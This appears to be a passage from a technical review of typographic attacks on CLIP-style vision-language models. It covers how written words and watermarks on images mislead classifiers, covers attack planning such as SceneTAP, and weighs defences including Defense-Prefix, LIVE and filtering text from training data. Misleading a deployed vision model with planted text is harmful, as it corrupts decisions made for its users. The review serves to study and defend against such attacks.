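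| The letters a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| "Shortcut" in Arabic | 7.8 | 4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the model reacts to the presence of a watermark and not to its content. That is right if "content" means what the text says, but the appearance of the characters also matters. The word "shortcut" raised accuracy on cartons by 4 to 40 points depending on the language, and Chinese numbers had more effect than the English word. Li and colleagues suggest that complex shapes work best because they look most like the original watermarks.

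In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) examined 20 networks trained on images without captions, none of them a CLIP model. They watermarked 998 ImageNet pictures with random strings of seven characters, using Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and Arabic numerals. For each class, they calculated how often its score was higher for a picture with a watermark than for one without. A value of 0.5 means the watermark makes no consistent difference, and a value of 1 means every watermarked picture scores higher than every unmarked one.

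Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect, influencing the classes "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" as well as "carton". In GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, 285 of the thousand classes were sensitive to Chinese watermarks. The other scripts mostly raised the scores of classes naturally associated with text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

This measure can detect a small but consistent change in a score even if the predicted label stays the same, so the 285 sensitive classes may not all involve wrong answers. The strings were also random, so they couldn't show whether a network responds to the meaning of a word.

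A network trained on ImageNet's labels can learn to associate the carton watermark with "carton" because many of the carton pictures happened to contain it. To learn that written class names stand for their classes, the network would need enough pictures of each class with the right name on them. CLIP can learn such links for a huge number of words because captions supply them. Changing the word on a note from "iPod" to "pizza" therefore shifts CLIP's prediction toward a different label, while changing the characters in the watermark mostly affects how strongly the ImageNet-trained network's prediction shifts toward "carton".

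ImageNet-W tests for a learned visual pattern. It probably can't test for CLIP's shortcut of following written words, because its watermark is in Chinese and CLIP doesn't seem to connect Chinese words with their meanings. Adding English class names to the same pictures, as ImageNet-Atr does, lowers CLIP's accuracy far more than the watermark does.

Waterbirds, CelebA and ImageNet-9 don't vary text at all, and ImageNet-W varies it without using words that CLIP is likely to understand. The broader claim that benchmarks of this kind "never" test text is false if it includes every test made from ImageNet's pictures.

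### Tests in which reading gives the right answer

Radford and colleagues included text in their original tests of CLIP. In one, the model has to classify sentences from film reviews, rendered as images, as positive or negative. In another, it has to detect hateful memes, which often depend on both the words and the image behind them.

These tasks measure how well a model reads. A model that ignored the writing would do badly on the film reviews, since the pictures contain no other clue to the answer. A high score is therefore desirable, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the writing didn't match the object.

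Understanding a meme requires combining its words and picture, which may seem to suggest different things. The word on a note stuck to an apple, however, is irrelevant to identifying the fruit. To detect a shortcut, a test has to include pictures in which the writing is irrelevant to the right answer and suggests a wrong one.

### Methods tested only on backgrounds

Several researchers have used Waterbirds to show that they reduced CLIP's reliance on backgrounds. In *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2024) identified ten parts of each network, mostly attention heads, whose output was closely associated with locations but not with birds. They replaced each part's output with its average over the dataset. This raised CLIP's worst-group accuracy from 50.7% to 74.4% without training on Waterbirds' labels.

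Yang and colleagues trained only CLIP's final projections, adding loss terms that separate the birds from their backgrounds. This raised the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy from 34.0% to about 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning with CLIP's own loss did almost as well for this model, at 89.7%. Ranasinghe and colleagues changed how the image encoder starts its training and how it combines information from different parts of the picture. This reduced the accuracy gap between matching and conflicting backgrounds from about 32 points to between 2 and 4.

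None of these three papers reports a typographic test among its main experiments, and the improvement may not carry over to one. Balasubramanian and colleagues removed information about places, but different heads may carry written words. CLIP also rescales every image vector to length 1, so removing background variation could increase the share of the vector that comes from any writing in the picture.

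For each element of the image vector, Ranasinghe and colleagues' model takes the strongest response from any position in the picture. This seems to help it pick out a bird against a conflicting background. A written word can also produce a strong response, so this method might not help when the picture contains writing.

Some researchers do test for more than one cue. Joseph and colleagues tested writing and backgrounds, and Li and colleagues tested their method on watermarks, textures and backgrounds. Li's method trains several final layers, each on pictures altered in one way, and another classifier that sets the weight of each layer. On the ResNet-50, it reduced the accuracy lost to the watermark from 25 points to 6 and the accuracy gained on cartons from 30 points to 10. It also reduced the gaps for texture and background.

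By contrast, training the final layer on pictures with altered textures reduced the texture gaps but raised the gain on cartons from 30 points to 36. Li and colleagues think this is because the watermark stays visible, or even stands out more, when the texture around it changes. The evidence for this side effect is weak, because with only 50 carton pictures, six points is three answers. The much larger changes on UrbanCars are a better reason to test several cues together.

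These papers show that a paper can report a large gain in worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without measuring the effect of written words. There are too few of them to show how common typographic tests are among methods for removing CLIP's shortcuts.

### A test with four kinds of text

One option is to look for writing already in the benchmarks. Bykov and colleagues had to exclude two pictures from a sample of 1,000 ImageNet images because they already had Chinese watermarks. This doesn't give a rate for other writing, such as shop signs, packaging and photographers' names. A text-spotting program like the one Lin and colleagues ran on LAION-2B could count such writing in ImageNet, CelebA and Waterbirds, and someone may already have done this.

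Even with a full count, existing writing would be a poor test, because it mostly agrees with the object it is on. It is better to show the model the same picture under four conditions:

1. **No text:** a blank note covers part of the picture.
2. **Matching text:** the note has the name of the correct class.
3. **Conflicting text:** the note has the name of another class on the list of candidates.
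4. **Irrelevant text:** the note has a word unrelated to any of the candidates.

The note should have the same size, colour and position each time, and the words should be similar in length and lettering. Comparing the picture with a blank note to an unaltered copy would also show how much the note itself matters.

*Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features* (2022) provides a precedent in medical imaging. The researchers assigned a different symbol to each of five diagnostic labels, then added correct symbols to about 81% of the training chest X-rays and incorrect ones to about 9%. They tested the models on the original images, on images where a symbol agreed with the label, and on images where it conflicted. A model that relies on the symbols should do very well when they agree and very badly when they conflict. The symbols mean nothing outside this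 dataset, so the model has to learn them in training, whereas CLIP already associates many words with objects.

The condition with irrelevant text is what separates the effect of a word's meaning from the effect of having any writing there. Let $A_0$, $A_m$, $A_c$ and $A_i$ be the accuracy with no text, matching text, conflicting text and irrelevant text. The loss from a conflicting word then splits into two parts:

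$$A_0-A_c=(A_0-A_i)+(A_i-A_c)$$

The difference $A_0-A_i$ is the cost of having any word on the note, and $A_i-A_c$ is the extra cost of the word naming a wrong class. Similarly, $A_m-A_i$ shows how much a correct word helps. Different kinds of model should produce different patterns:

| Model | Matching | Irrelevant | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores writing | no change | no change | no change |
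| Associates any writing with one class | lower | lower | lower |
| Follows what the words mean | higher | little change | lower |

The second row describes a model with something like the carton shortcut, and its errors should mostly fall into the same class whatever the word is. (Its accuracy on that one class would rise instead.)

Here is an invented example. Suppose that a model's accuracy is 80% without text, 92% with matching text, 78% with irrelevant text and 45% with conflicting text. A conflicting word costs 35 points, of which 2 come from the presence of a word and 33 from what it says. Now suppose that an ordinary test set has writing on 10% of its pictures, and that nine out of ten of those words match the object. The model would score

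$$0.90\times 80+0.09\times 92+0.01\times 45\approx 80.7$$

or slightly more than the 80% it would get with no writing anywhere. Such a test set would make the shortcut look mildly useful.

Using the same pictures in all four conditions also makes the comparison more precise. If the model classifies 1,000 pictures once with each of two words, and is right with only one of the words on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is at most about one percentage point. With 50 pictures, as in the carton class, it would be about 4.5 points.

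The irrelevant words should not be associated with one label much more than the others. "Katsu", for example, would be a poor choice in a test that includes Japan. Researchers could compare each word's text vector with those of the candidate labels, leave out words that are much closer to one label than to the others, and use several words in case one has an unexpected association. They should also say how they chose the conflicting words.

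The same design works with existing benchmarks. Adding the four text conditions to Waterbirds, which has two types of bird and two backgrounds, would give 16 groups. Researchers could then calculate worst-group accuracy over all 16 and check whether a method that reduces the effect of the background also changes the effect of the words. They should also report accuracy for each group, because worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show which cue caused the errors.

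## Prompts that mention the writing, and whether CLIP's answer is an error

When CLIP chooses "a photo of an iPod" for an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it, the prompt may be partly at fault, because it doesn't specify whether the picture has to show the device or the word. Clearer prompts help, but the ones that help most require knowing what is written on the note. Ambiguity also isn't the whole problem, since CLIP makes similar errors in tests that involve no prompt.

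### The case that CLIP is not mistaken

Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, made this argument in 2021 in issue 142 of his Alignment Newsletter. He noted that CLIP had to complete a caption like "an image of ..." with a single ImageNet class. No class is called "apple with a piece of paper saying iPod", so CLIP could represent the scene correctly without its answer showing this. He cautioned against claims such as "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod".

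Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, replied in the comments that CLIP can tell the difference and that reading the note is a strength. He added that class names can be ambiguous even without writing in the picture. One pet dataset, for example, has a class called "boxer". In the next Alignment Newsletter, Shah reported demonstrations, credited to Noa Nabeshima, in which better prompts made the attacks much less effective. He took these as proof that CLIP recognizes an apple with paper on it, though his summary gives no success rates.

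A word in a web caption can refer to an object in the image or to writing in it. "iPod" can accompany a photograph of the device or an advertisement that shows only its name. In Maini and colleagues' sample of LAION pairs, about a fifth of the images had writing that matched the caption and no other useful visual content. Training rewarded CLIP for matching both kinds of picture to the same word.

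*Task Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Menon, Chandratreya and Vondrick, 2022) describes typographic attacks as one kind of "ambiguity attack", which works because nobody has specified which task the model should do. The researchers collected photographs with human labels for objects, actions and written words, then had CLIP choose between two correct answers. When the options were an object in the picture and a word written in it, CLIP chose the object 50.3% of the time and the word 49.7%.

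For a single photograph, CLIP usually gave one answer a high probability, but it was hard to predict which one. Small writing sometimes outscored a large object. Some of this apparent confidence may come from the scale factor CLIP applies to similarity scores, which turns small differences into probabilities near 0 or 1.

Shah's issue 142 also summarises a test by Stanislav Fort, who added the correct class name to pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%. With the correct name on the picture, both senses of the prompt lead to the same answer, so the result fits the ambiguity argument, but it would also happen if CLIP simply followed the writing.

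### What ambiguity does not explain

"A photo of an apple" describes an apple with an "iPod" note on it better than "a photo of an iPod" does. The second description would be true only in the unusual sense of a photo of the word. Materzyńska and colleagues write that people would never confuse an object with its written name, and they treat the change in CLIP's answer as a failure to tell the two apart.

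Some attacks don't fit the argument. A photo of a dog with dollar signs drawn over it shows neither a piggy bank nor the words "piggy bank". The same goes for "katsu" and the label "Japan".

Goh and colleagues' automated tests are even harder to explain by ambiguous prompts, because their linear probes used no prompts. The confusion must already have been in the image vectors. Ambiguity may therefore explain some of the cases where the written word is one of the labels, but the image encoder also mixes up evidence for a word with evidence for an object.

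### Four prompts that cross the object and the word

Cheng and colleagues tested more informative prompts on 500 ImageNet pictures, each with the name of a randomly chosen wrong class printed on it. Their simple set had two options, the object and the added word. For an apple labelled "iPod", their informative set would be:

- an image of apple with a word iPod written on top of it
- an image of iPod with a word iPod written on top of it
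- an image of apple
- an image of iPod

Cheng and colleagues found that the informative set improved classification by 30% for the smaller CLIP model they tested and 58% for the larger one (these are probably percentage points). They conclude that "CLIP itself is not flawed" and that its image encoder extracts complete information.

The improvement is good evidence that the image vector still encodes the apple, but much weaker evidence that CLIP represents which is the object and which is the word. Only one of the four options, the correct one, mentions both "apple" and "iPod", so a model that ignored word order would choose it too.

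To see why, suppose that the vector of a prompt is just the sum of its two nouns' vectors, rescaled to length 1. Let $s_a$ and $s_b$ be the picture's similarities to "apple" and "iPod", and $c$ the cosine similarity between the two nouns' vectors. The picture's similarity to any prompt that mentions both is then

$$\frac{s_a+s_b}{\sqrt{2+2c}}$$

With $c=0.5$ and the invented similarities used earlier for the apple with the note, 0.25 and 0.28, this comes to 0.306, which is higher than the 0.28 for "iPod" alone. At a scale of 100, the model would give the correct option in Cheng and colleagues' set a probability of 87%, even though it has no information about which noun is the object.

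A better test would use every combination of object and word:

| | Word is "iPod" | Word is "apple" |
|---|---|---|
| **Object is an apple** | an apple with the word "iPod" | an apple with the word "apple" |
| **Object is an iPod** | an iPod with the word "iPod" | an iPod with the word "apple" |

The same bag-of-words model would now give 48% each to "an apple with the word iPod" and "an iPod with the word apple", because both prompts contain the same nouns. To choose between them, a model has to identify which noun is the object and which is the written word.

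The test also needs a second picture, an iPod with an "apple" note, because CLIP might prefer one of the mixed prompts for an unrelated reason, such as how often similar sentences occur in captions. If it always chose that prompt, it would be right on one of the two pictures, for an accuracy of 50%. Counting a pair as correct only if CLIP labels both pictures correctly would reduce its score to zero. Random guessing between the two mixed prompts would get 25% of pairs right.

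Cheng and colleagues never offer the swapped prompt, and there may be no published test that does. The closest evidence is about colours and shapes. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes tests in which CLIP has to match a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle to a caption with the colours either correct or swapped. It confirms earlier findings that CLIP treats the contents as an unordered collection when it compares images with captions, but reports that this doesn't hold within images or within text alone. So the image and caption vectors may each record which colour belongs to which shape, even though the similarity between them doesn't reflect it.

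CLIP might handle written words better than coloured shapes, because its image vectors have partly separate directions for spelling and appearance, and web captions often describe mugs or T-shirts with a particular word on them. CLIP may therefore pass the four-prompt test, but the published improvements from informative prompts don't show that it does.

A prompt can't change what CLIP's image encoder attends to, because CLIP encodes images and text separately. Cheng and colleagues also use heat maps to argue that better prompts move the encoder's attention from the word to the object. These maps come from Grad-CAM, a method that shows which image regions contribute to a given score. A different prompt gives a different score and so a different map, even though the image vector stays the same.

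Menon and colleagues also found no prompt wording that steered CLIP consistently. They tried to specify the task by putting a phrase such as "This is a photo of text that reads" before every option. When CLIP had to choose between an object and a written word, asking for text increased the share of text answers by 11%, but asking for the object made it choose the object 9.22% less often.

### Knowing the word in advance

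Someone can write the prompt "an apple with the word iPod" only if they know that the note says "iPod", but an attacker can choose any word. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a paper on household robots, describes SceneTAP, which uses a language model to plan misleading text. It picks wording that suits the scene and puts it where it is most likely to mislead a model while looking natural to people.

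If the only possible words are the class names, a user could prepare a prompt for every pairing of object and written word. A thousand classes would need a million prompts, which is feasible because CLIP only has to encode them once. But the list would also include each prompt with the object and the word swapped, and a model that can't tell which noun is the object couldn't choose between the two versions. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem because they knew which word they had added.

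A text-recognition model could find the word and insert it into the prompts automatically, but this adds a second model, which may misread small or stylised letters. A system that can locate the writing could instead blur it and keep the ordinary prompts. Prompts that describe logos are even harder to write, and Qraitem and colleagues conclude that such prompts don't eliminate the threat.

Image-and-language assistants can follow an instruction to ignore written text even if it doesn't name the word. Cheng and colleagues added "unaffected by typographic texts" to their questions for LLaVA-1.5. When the model had to answer with only a letter, the phrase barely reduced the accuracy lost to misleading words (from 31.6 points to 30.1). When it described the picture first, the phrase reduced the loss from 24.1 points to 15.7. CLIP has no description step in which to apply an instruction, because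 its text encoder only produces a vector to compare with the image's vector.

### Defense-Prefix

Azuma and Matsui looked for an addition to the prompt that works regardless of which word appears in the image. Their method, Defense-Prefix, inserts an artificial word, or token, before the class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The token is a single vector in the list of word vectors that the text encoder takes as input. Training adjusts only that vector and leaves both encoders unchanged.

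They trained it on 100 ImageNet classes, using pairs of pictures with and without a wrong class name added. Let $x$ be the original picture, $\bar{x}$ the copy with the added word and $y$ the correct class. If $p$ gives CLIP's probabilities with ordinary prompts and $p_{\text{DP}}$ those with the token, the loss is

$$L=-\log p_{\text{DP}}(y\mid\bar{x})+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{DP}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

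The first term, the defence loss, is small when CLIP labels the altered picture correctly. The second, the identity loss, measures how much the token changes CLIP's probabilities on the original picture, which keeps "[DP] dog" close in meaning to "dog". Azuma and Matsui set the weight $\lambda$ to 3. These are the results for ViT-B/32:

| Pictures | Ordinary prompts | With the token |
|---|---|---|
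| Original pictures, ten datasets | 61.6% | 60.9% |
| Same datasets, word added by a program | 34.6% | 44.2% |
| Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs | 43.3% | 71.9% |
| PAINT photographs | 50.0% | 63.6% |
| RTA-100 photographs | 47.2% | 58.0% |

The token recovers about a third of the accuracy lost to words added by a program. Azuma and Matsui report an average gain of 17.7 points on the three photographic sets, but that average gives the small sets as much weight as RTA-100, which has 1,000 of the 1,281 photographs. If every photograph counts equally, the gain is about 13 points.

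Accuracy on original pictures fell by an average of 0.6 points, but the change varied between tasks. Accuracy on a set of textures fell from 44.6% to 40.6%, while accuracy on ImageNet rose slightly. Without the identity loss, the average on original pictures fell much further, to 55.4%.

Adding more tokens made the method worse. With three, average accuracy on original pictures was only 47.3%. Accuracy on the photographs was 64.5% with the token directly before the class name, 63.1% with it at the beginning of the prompt and 55.7% with it at the end. When Azuma and Matsui left out the defence loss, so that the token was never trained on a misleading word, accuracy on the photographs still rose from 46.8% to 51.2%. Some of the gain may therefore not come from learning to resist writing.

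Because the image vectors don't change, the token can only work by changing the text vectors. It plausibly moves them away from the directions CLIP uses for spelling. If a prompt's vector had no component in those directions, a matching word in the picture couldn't raise its score through them. The linear projection removes such directions from the vectors, but in Azuma and Matsui's tests it lowered accuracy on original pictures to 49.5%.

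Because the method doesn't change the image vectors, someone who has stored a large collection of them can add the token to new queries without processing the pictures again. But the token has to be trained for the model, and Azuma and Matsui used a different image encoder when they applied the method to object detection.

In those tests, the token partly protected object detection. It raised RegionCLIP's precision on COCO pictures with misleading words from 25.0 to 41.0 when the detector received the correct boxes. When the detector had to find the objects itself, precision rose only from 11.0 to 14.4, far below the 29.6 it reached on the original pictures.

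### Instructions for the image encoder

Menon and colleagues instead changed what enters the image encoder. For each task, they trained either a border of pixels to put around every picture or an extra token to process alongside the patches. CLIP chose the object 99.5% of the time with a token trained to favor objects, and the written word 99.2% of the time with one trained to favor text. Every option began with "This is a photo of a", so the prompts didn't indicate the task.

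These percentages may overstate how well the method directs CLIP to parts of the picture, because the candidates were always one object name and one written word. If object names and written words tend to have different text vectors, a learned addition could push every image vector toward object names, whatever the picture shows. A test with two object names, one for the object and one written on it, would be harder to pass this way.

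Mao, Lin and Chu (2026), in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, let the user give the image encoder an instruction in ordinary language. Their method, LIVE, works as follows:

1. A frozen text encoder turns an instruction, such as "What is the fruit?", into a vector.
2. A linear layer converts this vector into input for the vision transformer, which processes it together with the image patches.
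3. The resulting image vector depends on both the picture and the instruction, and the system compares it with the vectors of possible answers.

Mao and colleagues trained it on about 16.4 million combinations of picture, question and answer. The pictures came from ImageNet's training set, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the questions and answers. The team started from SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models rather than CLIP, and updated the image encoder's weights.

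In one illustration, they gave LIVE a picture of an apple labelled "iPod". When the instruction asked for the text, the attention from the instruction to the picture focused on the label, and when it asked for the fruit, it focused on the apple. They then measured both abilities on ImageNet pictures with the name of another class added:

| Task | SigLIP 2 | LIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Name the object, ignoring the text | 48.31% | 51.48% |
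| Name the class written on the picture | 10.48% | 38.99% |

The instruction to ignore text helped by 3.2 points, while LIVE gained 28.5 points at reading the text. SigLIP 2's figures may help explain the difference. If the pictures in the two tests were comparable, SigLIP 2 named the object about 48% of the time and the written class about 10%. The remaining 41% or so were other errors, perhaps because the label covered part of the object. Ignoring the text wouldn't necessarily correct those errors.

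Even the three-point gain may come from LIVE's training on ImageNet pictures rather than from the instruction. Comparing the same LIVE model with and without the words "Ignoring text" would settle this. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that current text encoders can struggle with negation, which may make an instruction to ignore something harder to follow than one to find it.

LIVE also lost some accuracy on ordinary pictures. With no instruction, one of the larger models was 49.32% accurate on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Mao and colleagues used Gemini to search for better wording and found that "Classify the main object" raised this to 68.18%. A user would therefore have to find an instruction that works well for each task. The image vectors also depend on the instruction, so a search engine would have to process its whole collection again for each new instruction.

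### The answer users get by default

Among these methods, Defense-Prefix gives the most direct evidence that CLIP's image vector contains more than its answer reflects. It leaves the vector unchanged and works without being given the misleading word, so any improvement must come from information already in the vector. LIVE is weaker evidence because it changes the image encoder and didn't start from CLIP.

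Shah's caution about what CLIP "thinks" is therefore reasonable. But users receive CLIP's highest-scoring label, which a handwritten note often changes, and their prompts are usually short and don't mention writing. Whether the resulting answer is an error depends on the use. Someone searching for "iPod" may welcome an advertisement that contains only the word, but a fruit-sorting machine that puts a labelled apple with the electronics has made a mistake, even if the image's vector is still similar to that of an apple.

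## Removing the shortcut by changing the training data or the weights

A CLIP model trained only on images without writing is barely affected by misleading words. It is also unlikely to learn to read, so it would be a poor choice for searching scanned documents or recognising products by their labels. Two other methods keep some images with text in the training data. One blurs the writing, and the other removes mainly the image-caption pairs that match only because of it. Another option is to adjust the weights of a finished model, which takes far less computation than training a new one.

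### Dropping the images or blurring the writing

Cao and colleagues ran a text detector over their 1.1 billion training pairs and made three new training sets. The first left out the roughly 410 million pairs whose images contained writing. The second kept every pair but blurred the writing until people couldn't read it. The third was a random sample of 0.7 billion pairs, about the size of the first set, which they used to check whether a change in accuracy came from removing text or just from having fewer pairs.

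They trained a ViT-B/16 on each set for 340,000 steps, or about 11 billion pairs including repeats. The last two columns are for ImageNet-Atr, which adds the name of a similar class to each picture.

| Training set | ImageNet | ImageNet-Atr | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.1 billion pairs | 68.66% | 35.73% | 32.9 |
| Random 0.7 billion pairs | 68.18% | 35.72% | 32.5 |
| All pairs, writing blurred | 68.34% | 45.78% | 22.6 |
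| Only pairs without writing, 0.7 billion | 70.77% | 68.78% | 2.0 |

Dropping the images that contained writing eliminated about 94% of the loss, while blurring eliminated less than a third. The random sample did almost exactly as well as the full set, so the smaller number of pairs can't explain the improvement.

Neither model was supposed to see readable words, so it is unclear why blurring worked so much less well. One possible reason is that text detectors miss some words. If an image has ten words and the detector finds nine, filtering drops the whole image, but blurring leaves the tenth word sharp. The caption may repeat that word, which could then be the best remaining clue to which caption belongs to the image. Another possible reason is that blurring keeps images such as book covers, whose captions may match nothing still visible. Cao and colleagues don't test either explanation.

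The model trained only on pairs without writing also scored 2.1 points higher on ordinary ImageNet pictures than the model trained on everything. Part of the reason is probably that it processed more pairs without writing. Both models processed 11 billion pairs, but about 37% of the pairs in the full set had writing, so the model trained on everything processed only about 7 billion without it.

This side benefit shrank with the larger ViT-L/14, where filtering raised ImageNet accuracy by only 0.3 points, from 75.99% to 76.29%. Cao and colleagues suggest that reducing the data hurts larger models more. That may explain part of the change, but the gain over the random sample of similar size also shrank, from 2.6 points to 1.2. A larger model may also be better at learning to read and recognise objects at the same time.

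Filtering's protection against misleading words did not shrink with the larger model, which scored 74.55% on ImageNet-Atr with filtering and 41.50% without. So for large models, the main reason to filter is to resist misleading words, and ordinary accuracy is a much weaker reason.

Cao and colleagues accept that their model may lose the ability to read. They argue that reading is a different problem from recognising what a picture shows, and that a separate text-recognition model should handle it. Such models can be small. Using two models seems reasonable for a system that sorts photographs by object, but detecting hateful memes would require another component to combine their outputs.

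### Keeping pairs that match without the writing

Many images with writing also show something useful, such as a wine bottle with the word "vintage" on it and the caption "vintage wine". *T-MARS*, short for Text Masking and Re-Scoring, is a method for keeping such pairs while dropping those that match only through their writing. It has four steps:

1. A text detector finds the areas of each image that contain writing. It doesn't have to read the words, which makes it about ten times cheaper than comparing them with the caption.
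2. A program fills those areas with the average colour of the surrounding pixels.
3. An existing CLIP model computes the similarity between the masked image and the original caption.
4. The program drops the half of the pairs with the lowest similarity and trains a new model on the rest, using the original, unmasked images.

Masking only helps to choose which pairs to keep, so the new model still sees every word in the remaining images.

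Maini and colleagues ran the method on the 500 LAION pairs they had sorted by hand and checked what it kept. The table also includes text matching, an older filter that drops a pair if at least five consecutive characters in the image also appear in the caption.

| What matches the caption | Pairs | Kept by text matching | Kept by T-MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| The visual content (no writing) | 234 | 99% | 67% |
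| The visual content (unrelated writing) | 49 | 89% | 71% |
| Both the visual content and the writing | 96 | 22% | 48% |
| Only the writing | 103 | 8% | 7% |
| Nothing | 18 | 100% | 29% |

T-MARS drops nearly all the pairs that match only through their writing, and it keeps more than twice as many pairs like the wine bottle as text matching does. But it also drops a third of the ordinary photographs without writing because their similarity to the caption was low, so it filters for general quality as well as for text.

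Without the masking step, T-MARS would keep the half of the pairs with the highest ordinary CLIP score. With 64 million LAION pairs, a ResNet-50 reached 26.3% on ImageNet without further filtering, 25.7% with this unmasked version and 32.5% with T-MARS. The gain therefore depends on hiding the writing before scoring, which fits the earlier finding that CLIP scores are higher for captions that repeat visible words.

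Maini and colleagues also tested the method on DataComp, where everyone starts from the same pool of web pairs and trains the same model for the same number of steps. These are the results for the pool of 128 million pairs:

| Filter | Pairs kept | ImageNet | Average over all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 million | 17.6% | 25.8% |
| CLIP score, top 30% | 38 million | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Text matching | 34 million | 29.4% | 34.3% |
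| T-MARS | 25 million | 33.0% | 36.1% |
| T-MARS and a second filter | 23 million | 33.8% | 36.2% |

On ImageNet, T-MARS alone beats CLIP filtering by 5.7 points. For this test, it used a fixed similarity threshold of 0.281 instead of keeping half the pairs. The 6.5-point advantage in the abstract is for T-MARS combined with the second filter, which removes pairs that a model forgets quickly when it trains on other data.

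A smaller experiment supports the decision to keep images with both useful content and writing. Maini and colleagues started with 180,000 captioned ImageNet pictures, added pairs of one type at a time, and measured the change in accuracy per million pairs added. The change was +0.23 for photographs without writing, +0.24 for photographs with unrelated writing, and +0.27 for photographs with their own title written on them. Pairs in which only the writing matched the caption changed accuracy by −0.89, about as bad as pairs with the wrong picture (−0.80).

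Each text-only pair in this experiment had the right title printed on a random picture from another dataset, so the picture contradicted the caption. Real book covers might do less harm, because they often have artwork that relates to the title, or no picture at all.

These results measure object recognition in ordinary pictures, which a filter can improve without making a model much harder to mislead. In the hand-sorted sample, 40% of the original pairs had writing that matched the caption, as did about 22% of the roughly 250 pairs that T-MARS kept. A model trained on the filtered data can therefore still lower its loss by reading, although most of those matching pairs also have something else in the picture that fits the caption.

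One result hints that this might be enough to weaken the shortcut. When Maini and colleagues left text-only pairs out of the small experiment, the model easily learned to ignore writing. But that model trained on far fewer pairs than any ordinary CLIP model, and the earlier subset experiments suggest that reading improves with more data. A straightforward check would be to test a T-MARS model on ImageNet-Atr or SCAM.

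### Lin and colleagues' text-free model

Lin and colleagues released a CLIP model trained on about 107 million LAION pairs whose images had no detected text. The table compares it with three other models. The reading score is each model's average similarity on the test with pictures of single words.

| | Text-free model | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | Unfiltered DataComp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 107 million | 400 million | 2 billion | 1.28 billion |
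| Reading score | 0.163 | 0.317 | 0.368 | 0.338 |
| ImageNet accuracy | 0.526 | 0.633 | 0.666 | 0.459 |
| Average over 38 datasets | 0.443 | 0.525 | 0.565 | 0.437 |

The text-free model seems to read much less well than the others, although these scores are only roughly comparable between models. Its score of 0.163 doesn't necessarily mean it can still read a little, because a picture of one word might score about the same with a different word. It could still have some reading ability, though, since the text detector missed some writing.

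In the table, the model trained with text removed scores about 11 points lower on ImageNet than OpenAI's CLIP. That gap can't be attributed to removing text alone, because OpenAI's model had nearly four times as many training pairs, and OpenCLIP had almost nineteen times as many. A model trained on more varied examples usually does better, whether or not they contain text.

Most of this difference in size comes from other filters, not from removing images with text. About 900 million of LAION-2B's images have no detected writing. From these, Lin and colleagues kept only pairs with a CLIP score above 0.3 and an aesthetics score above 0.45, and removed near-duplicates. These steps discarded almost nine tenths of the text-free pairs.

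The extra filters also make the comparison with DataComp unfair, this time in favor of the text-free model. That model beat the one trained on 1.28 billion unfiltered pairs by 6.7 points on ImageNet, despite training on a twelfth as many pairs. Some of that advantage must come from selecting better pictures and captions, which is unrelated to writing in the images.

A fair test would apply the same score thresholds and duplicate removal to all of LAION-2B, then draw 107 million pairs whether or not their images contain writing. The closest existing evidence comes from experiments that kept the number of pairs equal, where removing text raised ImageNet accuracy in both Lin and colleagues' small subsets and Cao and colleagues' much larger runs. The text-free model's lower accuracy is therefore more likely due to its smaller dataset than to the missing text.

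### The cost in reading ability

ImageNet accuracy shows little of what a model loses when it can't read. To measure this loss, Lin and colleagues trained BLIP, a model that can also write captions and answer questions, on different selections of 3 million LAION pairs. They then fine-tuned each version for several tasks. TextVQA consists of questions about writing in pictures, and TextCaps has captions that require reading. COCO and VQAv2 mostly require recognising what a picture shows.

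| Test | Random pairs | Text in every image | No text in any image | Text in every image, none repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA, accuracy | 15.36 | 19.05 | 13.65 | 13.97 |
| TextCaps, caption quality | 53.7 | 92.1 | 41.5 | 44.6 |
| TextCaps, finding the right image | 56.3 | 70.1 | 31.8 | 38.1 |
| VQAv2, accuracy | 71.1 | 68.9 | 71.2 | 71.1 |
| COCO, caption quality | 115.6 | 108.9 | 116.2 | 116.3 |
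| COCO, finding the right image | 48.9 | 42.9 | 50.0 | 49.6 |

(Caption quality is the CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption agrees with captions written by people and can exceed 100.)

Compared with training on random pairs, removing text lowered TextVQA accuracy by only 1.7 points, but all the scores on that test are too low to show a large drop. The harm is clearer on TextCaps, where the share of captions for which the model found the right image fell by 24.5 points. The same measure rose by about one point on COCO, so removing text is a poor choice for a general-purpose model.

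The gain on COCO might have been larger without the fine-tuning, which could have compensated for weak training on ordinary photographs in every version. However, the versions had the same fine-tuning for the reading tests, and the differences there remained large.

In the last column, every image contains writing but no caption repeats any of it exactly. BLIP read almost as badly after training on these pairs as after training on images without text. Text in the images was therefore not enough for BLIP to learn to read well, which supports the explanation that it learns mainly from captions that repeat that text.

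The last column also suggests that keeping the images with writing and dropping only the captions that repeat it would preserve more of the data but very little of the model's ability to read.

Training on the pairs that depend most on written text didn't give the best reading results either. When Lin and colleagues trained on pairs whose CLIP score fell by at least 0.2 after they removed the text from the image, TextVQA accuracy reached 21.06. With pairs whose score fell by at least 0.3, accuracy was only 18.44, and caption quality on COCO dropped from 98.7 to 95.3.

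### Averaging the weights of two models

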